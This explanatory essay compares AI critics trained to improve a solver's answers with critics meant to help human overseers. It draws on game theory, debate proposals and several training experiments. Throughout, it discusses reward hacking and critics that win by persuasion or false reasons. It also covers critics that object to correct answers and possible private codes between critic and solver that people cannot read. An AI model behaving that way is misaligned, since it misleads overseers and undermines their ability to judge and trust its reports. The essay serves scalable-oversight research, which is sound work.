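# AI Critics That Change a Model's Behavior and AI Critics That Inform a Human Overseer

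## The two uses of a critique

An AI critic is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it, then writes a critique of the answer. The answer usually comes from another language model, the solver, which research papers also call the actor, generator, policy or proposer. Developers can give the critique to the solver, which then tries to write a better answer, or show it to a person who has to decide whether to accept the answer.

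The overseer is the person who judges the solver's answer. This is hard when the answer is long or technical, or when the solver is better at the task than the overseer. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably evaluate on their own. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested critiques as one such method. They hypothesized that checking a critique is easier than checking the whole answer, just as confirming a bug somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it.

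Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the overseer with a judge, a model that decides whether an answer is right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge is weaker than the solver, roughly like a person supervising a more capable system.

### The two loops

In the first loop, a model answers, a critic critiques the answer, and the model revises it. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this loop to programming problems. The solver writes a program, and the critic critiques it after reading the problem and the program, without seeing any test results. The solver then uses the problem, its old program and the critique to write a new program, which scores 1 if it passes every test in a set and 0 otherwise. The loop can repeat until the critic judges the program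 correct.

A revision can also make a correct answer wrong. When the model Qwen2.5-Coder criticized its own programs without being trained as a critic, its revisions repaired 2.30% of the programs and broke 1.82%, so the share of correct programs rose only from 7.88% to 8.36%. Nobody has to read the critiques in this loop, and only the final program gets a score.

The second loop runs from answer to critique to human decision. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the narrator finally names him as "Minecraft Steve". Asked to summarize the story's setting, the solver places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. An overseer who reads this can check the story, find the name, and conclude that the summary has a flaw. In the experiments, people given such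 critiques found about 50% more flaws. The same critique also works in the first loop, where the revised summary sets the kingdom in Minecraft.

The same critique can both change a model's behavior and inform a human overseer. But when it informs an overseer, the process ends in that person's judgment, which usually isn't tested afterwards. If a reliable test existed, there would be much less need for the overseer.

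### Verdict, reason and suggested change

A critique can include a verdict (the answer is right or wrong), a reason (what is wrong, and where) and a suggested change. Xie and colleagues' critic produces a similarly structured critique, with an analysis, a list of improvements and a final judgment. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages, first to detect errors and then to offer constructive suggestions. Human critics follow similar instructions. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained experts reviewed AI-written video captions and explained what was wrong or missing and how to fix it.

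A critic with high verdict accuracy (one that is usually right about whether the answer is correct) often doesn't give good reasons. The clearest evidence comes from judges that write out their reasons before choosing the better of two answers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, comparing two sets of advertisements in which each ad was limited to 100 characters. Both models picked the set that the human expert preferred. The expert had four reasons, and o3 matched three of them, having counted the characters and noticed a missing product name. o3-mini matched none. It praised the emoji and gave one set credit for the words "Under 100 Characters" in a heading, without checking the length of the ads.

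*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a judge makes the right choice for an unsound reason, which it calls "spurious correctness". On one benchmark, the judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B chose correctly about equally often (74.7% and 74.1% of the time), but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. A third model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and graded whether the judges' reasons matched them, so the gap between the two judges is more informative than the exact percentages, which depend on Gemini's standards.

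Which parts of a critique matter depends on the reader. A solver can benefit from the suggestion alone, even one with very little detail. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li et al., 2026), a small model criticized the answers of a model nearly four times its size. Its critiques only had to give a useful direction, such as checking a boundary case. On a test of instruction following, the solver got sixteen attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The solver solved 77.8% of problems without critiques and 90.8% with them. The researchers then picked one of the sixteen critiques at random and attached it to all sixteen answers, so nearly every answer came with a critique written for a different answer. The solve rate was still 88.5%.

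An overseer could do very little with a critique written about a different answer from the one under review. Some of the solver's gain may come from having a second attempt, since the comparison includes no run in which the solver revised without a critique. Still, the content of a critique does matter to solvers. On a set of hard science questions, critiques that the researchers picked because they had misled the solver lowered its solve rate to 83.3%, just below the 83.8% it reached with no critique.

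An overseer needs a verdict and a reason they can check. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked six current models to review short programs with either a bare verdict or a verdict, an explanation and a fix. The longer format caught hardly any more bugs. After Farrag corrected the benchmark's labels, reviewers missed 1.0% of buggy programs with the bare verdict and 0.8% with the full review. The longer format also made them wrongly reject more correct programs, 5.9% instead of 3.7%. For an automated pipeline that reads only the verdict, that is a drawback with almost no benefit. A developer benefits much more, because when the reviewers correctly rejected a program, the explanation identified the planted bug in 99.5% of cases, according to model judges, and the fix passed the tests in 93.1%.

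The explanations also helped reveal errors in the benchmark. Farrag checked programs that the benchmark listed as correct but the reviewers had rejected, and in one round found 39 more that were faulty. In 29 of those cases, a reviewer had named the actual defect. If the reviewers had given only verdicts, these rejections would have looked like their mistakes.

Reasons are useful to an overseer only if they are true, and on harder material they frequently aren't. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026), experienced programmers checked 1,756 explanations from three automatic repair systems and found that 69.3% were wrong. Those systems ran on old models (CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o), and many of the bugs came from real software projects, while Farrag's reviewers were current models reading short functions. Neither this figure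 nor Farrag's is a general rate. Each programmer took about three minutes to check an explanation, even with the human developer's own fix alongside.

In one case, the repair passed every available test but was still wrong. The explanation blamed a step that was correct, so a developer who checked the explanation might have caught the error. A developer who trusts a false explanation is worse off. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a small experiment with programmers, describes plausible suggestions that sent people in a fruitless direction. Experts could often tell that something was wrong, while novices were at serious risk of failing the task.

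Some researchers score the two uses separately. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares critiques with reference critiques and separately measures the revisions they lead to. The scoring guide in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) focuses on whether a critique is a "useful intervention for revision" and includes faithfulness to the actual answer as one of several criteria.

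### One bug, three critiques

The difference shows in a small program meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. The expression `a % b` is the remainder after dividing `a` by `b`.

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

The function is supposed to call itself with smaller and smaller numbers until the second one reaches zero. The bug is in the last line, which puts the remainder in the first position, so the second number never changes. Unless that number starts at zero, the function keeps calling itself until Python raises an error. Critique A below is based on Claude Haiku's review of this bug, as reported by Farrag. Critiques B and C are invented for comparison.

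| Critique | Verdict | Reason | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | gcd(35, 21) leads to gcd(14, 21), which then calls itself with the same numbers forever | Use gcd(b, a % b) in the last line |
| B | Wrong | The function fails only when the first number is larger than the second | Use gcd(b, a % b) in the last line |
| C | Wrong | None | Start again |

All three critiques can lead the solver to a correct program that passes the tests. With A or B, the solver makes the same edit, and gcd(35, 21) then reduces to gcd(21, 14), gcd(14, 7) and gcd(7, 0), which returns 7. With C, it discards the program and writes a new one, which is not hard for a model that has seen this algorithm many times.

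A human overseer learns quite different things from the two critiques. Critique A is correct that the next call is gcd(14, 21) again, since 14 divided by 21 leaves a remainder of 14. The overseer can check this arithmetic in a minute without trusting the critic. Critique B leaves the overseer with the false belief that gcd(21, 35) works, when it also runs forever. An overseer who believed B might keep the old code and just put the smaller number first, and the program would still never finish. If they instead applied B's fix and tested it, they would have a working program but would misunderstand why the old one failed.

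Critique C's verdict is true, but the overseer can't tell that from the critique, because the same few words could be written about a correct program. The critique helps only someone who already has reason to trust the critic.

Solvers do receive feedback like C. When Xie and colleagues prepared example critiques for training, their template for a completely failing program suggested restarting from scratch. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained solvers with only a message such as "Let's try again" after each wrong answer, and accuracy over several turns rose by up to 14%. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) used a similar message and found little benefit. In both studies the message appeared only after a wrong answer, so it reliably signaled an error, whereas a critic that has to judge the answer itself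 can be mistaken.

### Training a critic on its effect

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so training a critic this way requires a score for each critique. Xie and colleagues considered the quality of a critique hard to measure directly and measured its effect instead. Their method samples several critiques of the same program, gives each one to the solver, and tests the revised programs. Each critique receives its revised program's score, which is then compared with the group's average. Suppose a group consists of A, B, C and a fourth critique that leads to a failing program. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their average is 0.75. After division by the standard deviation, A, B and C each get a training signal of about +0.58, and the fourth gets about −1.73. The critic becomes less likely to write the fourth critique, and A gets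 no advantage over B or C.

A revision reward is given to the critic when the solver's revised answer is correct. The other common choice is a conviction reward, given when a judge sides with the critic. Jin and colleagues, who used revisions to select critiques, recognized that relying on the outcome alone may keep critiques that are vague, irrelevant, or unrelated to the improvement. They added a second check on whether the critique was relevant and useful as guidance.

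Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in how developers measure it, without doing the intended task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces it to proxies, such as user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and passing tests standing in for working code. For example, Lai and colleagues trained the same solver model twice, once with RRM-32B supplying the reward and once with Qwen3-14B. The reward rose steadily both times, but on separate tests the model trained with RRM-32B got much worse while the other kept improving. The two judges may differ in more than the soundness of their reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

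Whether critiques B and C count as reward hacking depends on what the critic is for. If the developers only want a working program, B and C succeeded. If they want a critic that can inform an overseer, the revised program's score is a proxy for that, and B received the full score even though it described the bug falsely.

Persuasion, similarly, means influencing a reader in a way that would work equally well if the claim were false. It does not require a lie or any intention to mislead. C's verdict is true, but any effect it has on an overseer would be the same if the program were correct. A reader who follows A's trace is not being persuaded in this sense, because the arithmetic would be wrong if the program were correct. But A is also persuasion for a reader who is impressed by the trace without following it.

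A critic rewarded for changing a solver's answer or a judge's verdict might well learn to write critiques like A, since accurately describing a bug helps the solver fix it and helps persuade the judge. It might also learn to write critiques like B and C, or some other kind that persuades a judge better than any of the three. The question is when each of these happens, and what that means for scalable oversight, where critiques have to help people judge correctly.

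## What theory predicts for each kind of reward

What a critic learns in training depends on what its score measures. Developers can choose from five main kinds of reward, which differ in what they compare with the truth.

| Reward | The critic earns it when | What the reward compares with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Revision reward | the solver's revised answer is correct | The revised answer |
| Conviction reward | the judge decides the way the critic argued, for example by rejecting the answer | Nothing |
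| Judge-accuracy reward | the judge decides correctly about the original answer | The judge's decision |
| Verdict reward | the critic's own verdict is correct | The verdict |
| Approval reward | a person rates the critique highly | Nothing, beyond what the rater happens to check |

Developers can use conviction and approval rewards on tasks where nobody knows whether the solver is right, which is where overseers most need help. The other three rewards require some way to establish the truth during training, such as tests for a program, and the critic then has to apply what it learned to tasks that have no such test.

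None of the five rewards compares the critique's reason with the truth, unless a rater chooses to check it. A reason affects the score only through its effect on whoever reads it, and nobody reads it under the verdict reward. In *Critique-RL*, this reward is 1 if the critic's verdict matches the answer's true correctness and 0 otherwise. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses a similar reward for a model that critiques its own reasoning after every step. The individual steps have no labels, so only the verdict on the final answer counts. According to the paper, this should discourage false judgments at earlier steps, since they can lead to a false final verdict. But a critic that misdescribes a bug still gets the full score if it correctly concludes that the answer is wrong.

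Combining rewards doesn't entirely close this gap. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards both a correct verdict and a successful revision. Critique B of the `gcd` program, which gave a false account of the bug and a working fix, would earn both rewards. It would also earn a judge-accuracy reward if the judge believed the false account and rejected the program. Still, critics can learn to give true reasons even when the reward doesn't require them. *RefCritic*'s critics were good at finding the faulty step in mathematical solutions, although their training included no signal about individual steps.

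For writing tasks that have no test, developers replace "correct" with "better". In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), the solver writes several revisions after each critique, and the critique's reward depends on how they compare with the original answer in a preference judgment. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* compares three rewards of this general kind, with a model as the rater:

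- One rates the critique alone and averages six scores, so faithfulness to the answer makes up a sixth of the total.
- Another rates only whether the revision improved on the original, and the rater never sees the critique. A persuasive critique can't win over this rater, but a false one costs nothing if the revision is good.
- The third shows the rater everything and asks, among other things, whether the critique targeted a real weakness and whether that weakness improved.

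The third comes closest to rewarding a true reason, as far as the rater can recognize one.

### What a revision reward leaves open

Call the task *x*, the original answer *y*, the critique *c* and the revised answer *y′*. *R(y′)* is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Slightly rearranged, the quantity that Xie and colleagues train their critic to maximize is

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\sum_c Q(c \mid x,y)\, v(c)\Big], \qquad v(c) = \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x,y,c)\, R(y')$$

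*Q* is the probability that the critic writes a given critique, and π is the probability that the solver responds with a given revision. So *v(c)* is the chance that the solver gets the answer right after reading critique *c*, and *J* is that chance averaged over the critiques the critic might write.

The content of the critique affects this formula only through *v(c)*. Two critiques of the same answer have the same value if they give the solver the same chance of success, even if their content differs. A critique that contains a correct program but no diagnosis would do at least as well as most.

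Xie and colleagues subtract a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the critic, as does *Critique-RL*. At the optimum of this objective, critiques with equal *v(c)* keep the relative odds they had in that earlier version. If the earlier version wrote a true diagnosis three times as often as a false one that worked equally well, the trained critic would do the same. So where the truth of a reason makes no difference to the solver, the critic's accuracy should depend mostly on the model the developers started with.

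Even where a true reason helps, the training signal can be weak. Suppose the solver succeeds 90% of the time after a true diagnosis and 80% after a false one. Because each revision only passes or fails, it takes about 100 revisions after each kind of diagnosis for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. If every critique in a group leads to a passing program, all the scores are equal and the critic learns nothing from that group.

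Verdicts can matter more to the solver, but the reward for getting them right can also be small. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and changes its answer only when a critic says it is wrong. When told this, the solver corrects 30% of its wrong answers and makes 5% of its right ones wrong.

| Critic | Repaired, as a share of all answers | Spoiled, as a share of all answers | Correct after revision | Verdict accuracy |
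|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verdicts | 12% | 0% | 72% | 100% |
| Always says "wrong" | 12% | 3% | 69% | 40% |
| Always says "right" | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% |

The critic that always outputs "wrong" gives an overseer no information about any particular answer, yet it scores only three points below a perfect critic. It also scores nine points above the critic that always outputs "right", whose verdicts are more accurate. If the solver never changed a right answer to a wrong one, the perfect critic and the one that always outputs "wrong" would both reach 72%, so training would not favor the perfect one.

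A critic with real but uncertain information would also be pushed toward objecting. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, given what the critic can detect. Saying "wrong" gains 0.30*q* through repairs and loses 0.05(1 − *q*) through spoiled answers, so it increases the expected reward whenever *q* is above 1/7, or about 14%. Under a verdict reward, the threshold is 50%. A critic rewarded for improving answers should therefore call an answer with a 20% chance of being wrong "wrong", while a critic rewarded for its verdicts should call it "right". The low threshold is sensible for improving answers, but an overseer who takes "wrong" to mean "probably wrong" would reject many good answers.

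The threshold depends on the solver. If criticism were more likely to make the solver abandon a right answer than fix a wrong one, the threshold would rise above 50%, and the critic would do best not to criticize some answers that were probably wrong.

*Critique-RL* tried two variations on the basic revision reward. The first subtracts the correctness of the original answer. This makes the reward depend on whether that answer was right, but it doesn't change how critiques of the same answer rank, because it subtracts the same amount from each. The second gives a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one right. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 14% to about 3%, because spoiling a right answer now loses a fifth as much reward. In *Critique-RL*'s experiments, the second variation produced more aggressive critics than the other two rewards.

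Developers can also train how the solver reacts to criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) does this with a reward that depends on how correctness changes after feedback, so turning a right answer wrong counts differently from leaving a wrong answer wrong. Learning to keep right answers when a critic wrongly objects makes the solver better but less useful for training a critic, because false objections then barely reduce the critic's reward.

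### A critic that earns more for every rejection

A conviction reward gives the critic 1 for every answer the judge rejects, so any pressure toward the truth has to come from the judge. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how far a persuader can sway a perfectly rational judge. Its example is a prosecutor who gains from every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The same calculation applies to the critic.

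Suppose 30% of answers are wrong. The judge knows this and rejects an answer only if it is at least as likely to be wrong as right. Without a critic, the judge accepts everything and is right 70% of the time. The critic's best policy is to object to every wrong answer and to 3/7 of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, it objects to 30 wrong ones and 30 right ones, and passes the other 40. An answer the critic objects to is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the judge rejects it.

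| The critic objects to | Answers rejected | Judge's decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| No answers, or all of them | 0% | 70% |
| Wrong answers only | 30% | 100% |
| All wrong answers and 3/7 of right ones | 60% | 70% |
| All wrong answers and half of right ones | 0% | 70% |

The critic gets 60% of answers rejected although only 30% are wrong. The judge is right about 70% of answers, made up of the 30% that are wrong and the 40% that drew no objection. Accepting every answer would give the same accuracy. In the last row, the critic objects so often that an answer it objects to has only a 46% chance of being wrong, so the judge ignores the objection.

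The judge in this model knows the critic's policy and draws the correct conclusion from every critique. The critiques are informative, since an answer that draws no objection is certainly right. But they don't improve the judge's accuracy, because the critic objects to as many right answers as it can while still getting the judge to reject every answer it objects to. The same happens for any share *p* of wrong answers below one half. The critic gets a share 2*p* of all answers rejected, and the judge is right 1 − *p* of the time, the same as without a critic.

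This depends on the judge making a yes-or-no decision. If the critic's reward were instead the judge's stated probability that the answer was wrong, a rational judge's stated probability would average 30% under every critic policy. The critic would then gain nothing by exaggerating or by being informative.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader commits to a policy before learning the facts, that the judge knows the policy, and that the persuader can't distort the result afterwards. They call this assumption strong, but it may suit a trained critic better than it suits most people, because the critic's weights don't change from one answer to the next and a judge can learn from its record how often its objections are correct.

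They also prove that no other form of communication would give the persuader more than 60%, but this limit holds only if the judge is rational. If a judge rejected every answer the critic objected to, the critic could object to all of them, and the judge would be right only 30% of the time.

### Advice without commitment

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't verify. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, consider the same prosecutor without the commitment. The judge knows that the prosecutor would ask for a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and so ignores the request and always acquits. A critic in this position would get nothing rejected, and the judge would be right 70% of the time, as before.

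Kamenica and Lin also consider a prosecutor who can commit but must treat all guilty defendants alike and all innocent ones alike. That prosecutor does best by revealing the truth. A similar rule for critics would be hard to enforce, because correct answers differ in ways unrelated to correctness. Among correct programs, a critic could object only to those with unusual variable names. Kamenica and Lin similarly describe how a school that gains from committing to a grading policy prefers to give different grades to students who are alike in every relevant respect.

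Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that an adviser who always wants the same outcome can sometimes gain credibility by degrading the information that serves its own interest. This doesn't help in the example here, where the judge can only accept or reject.

An adviser conveys more information when the conflict of interest is only partial. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the adviser then divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in. Under their assumptions, advice becomes more informative as the two sides' interests come closer.

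For example, suppose the seriousness of a flaw is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The judge wants to deduct that amount, and the critic wants a deduction 0.1 higher. The critic can't credibly report the exact number, because it would gain by adding 0.1. It can credibly say "minor" for flaws below 0.3 and "serious" for the rest. The judge then deducts the average of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. For a flaw of exactly 0.3, the critic would like a deduction of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by misreporting. With a bias of 0.1, no scale with more than two levels is credible. If the bias shrinks to 0.02, five levels become possible, and at 0.25 or more the critic can convey nothing.

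This is more hopeful about critics that tend to exaggerate slightly. An overseer could still learn from them roughly how bad a flaw is, but should not put much trust in their fine distinctions of severity.

### When accuracy pays

So far the judge has had no way to check what the critic says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical studies of direct communication into two groups. In the first, known as "cheap talk", an adviser can lie without penalty. In the second, information is verifiable, so an adviser can withhold facts but can't lie about them. Critiques fall between the two. A reader can verify that `gcd(14, 21)` calls itself with the same numbers, but may have no quick way to verify that a program is "unlikely to scale".

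The main argument for expecting accurate critics even under rewards that ignore the truth is that a false objection is less likely to survive checking than a true one. If the critic can find the real flaw, pointing it out is often the easiest way to persuade the reader.

The argument applies to solvers too. If a solver follows a critique whose diagnosis is false, it will usually write a bad program and the critic will lose the reward, so the critic has an incentive to give true reasons. That incentive is weaker when the solver can find the bug itself, when it solves the task afresh after any criticism, or when the critique includes a correct suggestion alongside the false diagnosis. Critics should therefore have less incentive to give true reasons when solvers are stronger.

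When a judge decides the reward, the critic's best strategy depends largely on whether the answer is wrong. Suppose the judge catches a false objection with probability *d* and rejects the answer if the objection seems to hold, which earns the critic a reward of 1. When the answer is wrong, a true objection always works and a false one works only 1 − *d* of the time, so the critic should name the real flaw. When the answer is right, the critic has no real flaw to name, but a false objection still earns 1 − *d* on average, while silence earns nothing. Checking objections therefore makes the critic accurate about wrong answers but is not enough to stop it from attacking right ones.

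A penalty for getting caught can change that. If a rejection is worth 1 and the judge catches a false objection with probability *d*, the penalty has to exceed (1 − *d*)/*d* before silence has a higher expected reward than a false objection. The penalty must be more than 1 if the judge catches half of all false objections, and more than 9 if the judge catches one in ten. Real judges who miss most errors may also mistakenly penalize some true objections.

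Another remedy is to let the critic choose its side. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two models each state an answer and then argue before a human judge. They may state the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that if it does hold, and the judge always votes against a debater caught lying, the best strategy is never to lie.

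Irving and colleagues tested the idea with two programs that argued over which digit an image showed. The judge was a classifier that saw only the pixels the programs revealed, which they couldn't fake. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Few critiques consist entirely of evidence that can't be faked.

A reader can benefit from a biased adviser without checking everything. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who always wants a request accepted and a listener who can check only one of two facts. To apply the model to a critic, suppose an answer has two parts, each with an amount of error between 0 and 1, and all combinations are equally likely. The overseer should reject the answer if the errors add up to 1 or more. The critic knows both amounts and always wants a rejection.

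An overseer who ignores the critic can check one part and reject the answer if that part's error is at least 1/2, but this decision is wrong a quarter of the time. The overseer does better by asking the critic to point to a part with an error of at least 2/3, and rejecting only if the check confirms it. This reduces the error rate to one in six, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better. Although the critic would argue for rejection in any case, it helps by directing the overseer to a large error when there is one.

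The overseer also has to be suspicious when evidence is missing. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advisers who give a decision-maker verifiable information. If the decision-maker understands the subject and the advisers' interests, and reasons strategically, a single adviser may be enough to reveal all the relevant facts. Such an overseer would give no weight to critique C of the `gcd` program, which said only "wrong" and "start again", because a critic that had found a bug could have shown it.

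A less sophisticated decision-maker may need advisers with opposed interests. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the result, all the facts are revealed if, whatever they are, some adviser wants them known. A critic rewarded when answers are rejected won't reveal that an answer is right, but a second model rewarded when answers are accepted will. This again assumes that the reader can verify their claims.

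Two opposed advisers who say only true things can still mislead a judge who runs out of time. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyze debates in which each side can only reveal true facts. They exclude lies because an opponent could point one out and the judge could test and penalize it. If the question depends on ten facts and each side can reveal ten, the true answer wins because either side can reveal them all. If the question depends on eleven facts and each side can still reveal only ten, the outcome can be as wrong as possible in the worst case.

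Some questions are also harder to argue from one side. If a program is correct only when all of its parts are correct, a defender has to establish every part, while an opponent only has to avoid helping. The opponent can also distract the judge with true evidence. For example, a critic might point out in one sentence that a function never checks for empty input. The defender then has to show that every part of the program that calls the function rules out empty input, which may take a page. A judge who stops reading too early will reject a correct program, even though every statement the judge read was true.

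Irving and colleagues also worry about human judges. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and they may not follow a long technical exchange even if each step is simple. Irving and colleagues would accept an honest admission that a question is too hard to settle, but they warn that "successful lies could be disastrous".

An approval reward has the same weakness in a simpler form. True reasons should score better if raters check them. Otherwise, the score depends on how convincing the critique looks, so the critic can score well without finding a real flaw.

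### Private codes between models

A revision reward favors any text that leads the solver to a correct answer, even if the text means something different to a person. In principle, a critic and a solver could develop a private code, such as a stock complaint about style that makes the solver switch to another algorithm. A person reading the critique would learn nothing about the real flaw. The risk is probably greater when developers train both models together, since the solver can then learn to read the code while the critic learns to write it. Xie and colleagues kept the solver fixed, so their critic could exploit only the ways the solver already responded to critiques.

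The evidence on private codes is thin and indirect. Xie and colleagues trained their critic with Qwen2.5-Coder as the solver. On a set of hard programming problems, the critic's feedback raised Qwen2.5-Coder's success rate by up to 106.1% in relative terms, and raised that of GPT-4o, a stronger model not used in training, by up to 23.5%. A code that only the original pair understood should not have helped GPT-4o, so at least some of the benefit came from text that another model could use.

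This doesn't show that a person could use it too, because models that learned from much the same text may share habits that people lack. Part of the larger gain with the original partner could also still come from a code. Rewording the critiques before the solver reads them would be a more direct test, since a true diagnosis should still help after a code that depends on particular phrases has stopped working.

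## Experiments that reward the critic for a correct revision

Most experiments with revision rewards use programming or mathematics, where tests or an answer key can show whether a revised answer is correct. These experiments show fairly clearly whether a critic helped its solver. Several also measured the critic's verdicts, but few closely examined the reasons it gave.

### A critic trained on unit tests

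Xie and colleagues started with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder. They kept one fixed as the solver and trained the other as the critic on 18,820 competition problems that came with tests.

The critic first trained by imitation. The researchers ran the solver's programs and gave the critic the results as a hint. If a program passed only some of its tests, the hint contained a failing input, the expected output and the actual output. The critic saw this hint and wrote a critique that didn't mention it, then learned to write the same critique without the hint. This supervised training taught the critic correct verdicts, because the examples came from a model that had seen the test results. The critic then trained on the revision reward, in groups of eight critiques per program.

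The table gives the results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. Repaired and broken programs are shares of all programs.

| Critic | Correct after revision | Repaired | Broken | Verdict score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 61.19 |
| After supervised training | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 68.55 |
| After the revision reward | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 69.10 |

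For wrong programs, F1 combines the share that the critic catches with the share of its "wrong" verdicts that are true. The table's score averages this F1 with the F1 for correct programs, so both kinds count equally even if one is rare.

Supervised training produced nearly all of the improvement in verdicts but did not improve the programs. The revision reward raised the share of correct programs by 3.4 points, to the level the untrained critic reached when it could see the test results, but added only 0.55 to the verdict score.

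The average changed little because, during training on the revision reward, the F1 for one kind of program rose from 41.26 to 45.02 while the F1 for the other fell from 95.54 to 93.19. The paper labels the higher-scoring kind as programs that passed, but the labels are probably swapped. The starting scores are possible only if the higher-scoring kind makes up at least 88% of the programs, but only about 8% of the solver's programs passed.

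The numbers are consistent once the labels are reversed. If the verdicts and revisions cover the same programs, the scores imply that the supervised critic caught roughly 96% of wrong programs but accepted only 37% of correct ones. After training with the revision reward, it caught about 90% and accepted 63%. It objected less often, which would explain why it broke fewer programs. Its accuracy over all programs would have fallen from about 92% to 88%.

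The solver's reactions suggest why objecting less raised the reward. If the solver revised only the programs that the critic called wrong, the supervised critic's false objections broke a correct program about 61% of the time, while its true objections repaired a wrong one only about 4% of the time. At these rates, an objection raises the expected reward only when the program is more than about 94% likely to be wrong. The threshold was 14% for the solver in the earlier example, which rarely gave up a right answer.

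Repeating the loop helped further. After five rounds, 16.24% of programs were correct with the trained critic and 9.21% with the untrained one. The benefit carried over unevenly to GPT-4o, a stronger solver. The trained critic was the best of three critics on CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, one critique from the trained critic raised GPT-4o's success rate from 32.32% to 33.39%, while one from the untrained critic raised it to 35.36%. Some of what the critic learned may have been specific to the solver it was trained with.

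### A mixed reason with working advice

A sample critique from Xie and colleagues shows how little the revision reward depends on the reason a critique gives. The task is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The solver's program adds the number of substrings with at most *k* zeros to the number with at most *k* ones, so it wrongly counts a substring twice if it meets both conditions. For the string "10" and *k* = 1, the program returns 6, although the string has only three substrings.

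The critic correctly called the program wrong and mentioned the overlap between the two conditions. It also falsely claimed that the program fails to consider every substring. It then advised the solver to check each substring using nested loops. That advice leads to a correct program, so the critique would earn the full reward.

An overseer would have one true belief and one false belief about the program. They might also conclude that the original counting method was useless, when subtracting the overlap would have fixed it.

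The nested loops that the critic recommends are also slower. On LiveCodeBench, the share of the solver's programs that ran out of time rose from 10.54% without a critique to 16.61% after a critique from the trained critic. Advice to replace an efficient method with an exhaustive one may partly explain the increase, though the overall success rate still rose.

A critic could most easily earn a revision reward by writing out the solution. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues instructed their critic not to provide one, and *RefCritic* removed from its supervised training data critiques that might leak the answer.

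### Overcautious and overaggressive critics

*Critique-RL* tracked the critic's verdicts on right and wrong answers separately during training. Its preliminary experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers first trained the solver to revise its answers in line with critiques, then kept it fixed while training critics on three different rewards. *R* is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *y* is the original answer, and *y′* is the revision.

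$$r_{\text{refine}} = R(y'), \qquad r_{\Delta} = R(y') - R(y)$$

$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(y)=0 \text{ and } R(y')=1 \\ 0.2 & \text{if } R(y)=1 \text{ and } R(y')=1 \\ 0 & \text{if } R(y')=0 \end{cases}$$

With either of the rewards in the top line, the critic became overcautious and tended to encourage the solver to leave its answers alone. As a result, the solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it didn't get much better at correcting wrong answers. Theory predicts that these two rewards would have similar effects.

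The correction reward made the critic too aggressive. The solver fixed more wrong answers, but the critic also kept pushing it to change right ones. With each of the three rewards, the solver was less accurate than the researchers had hoped.

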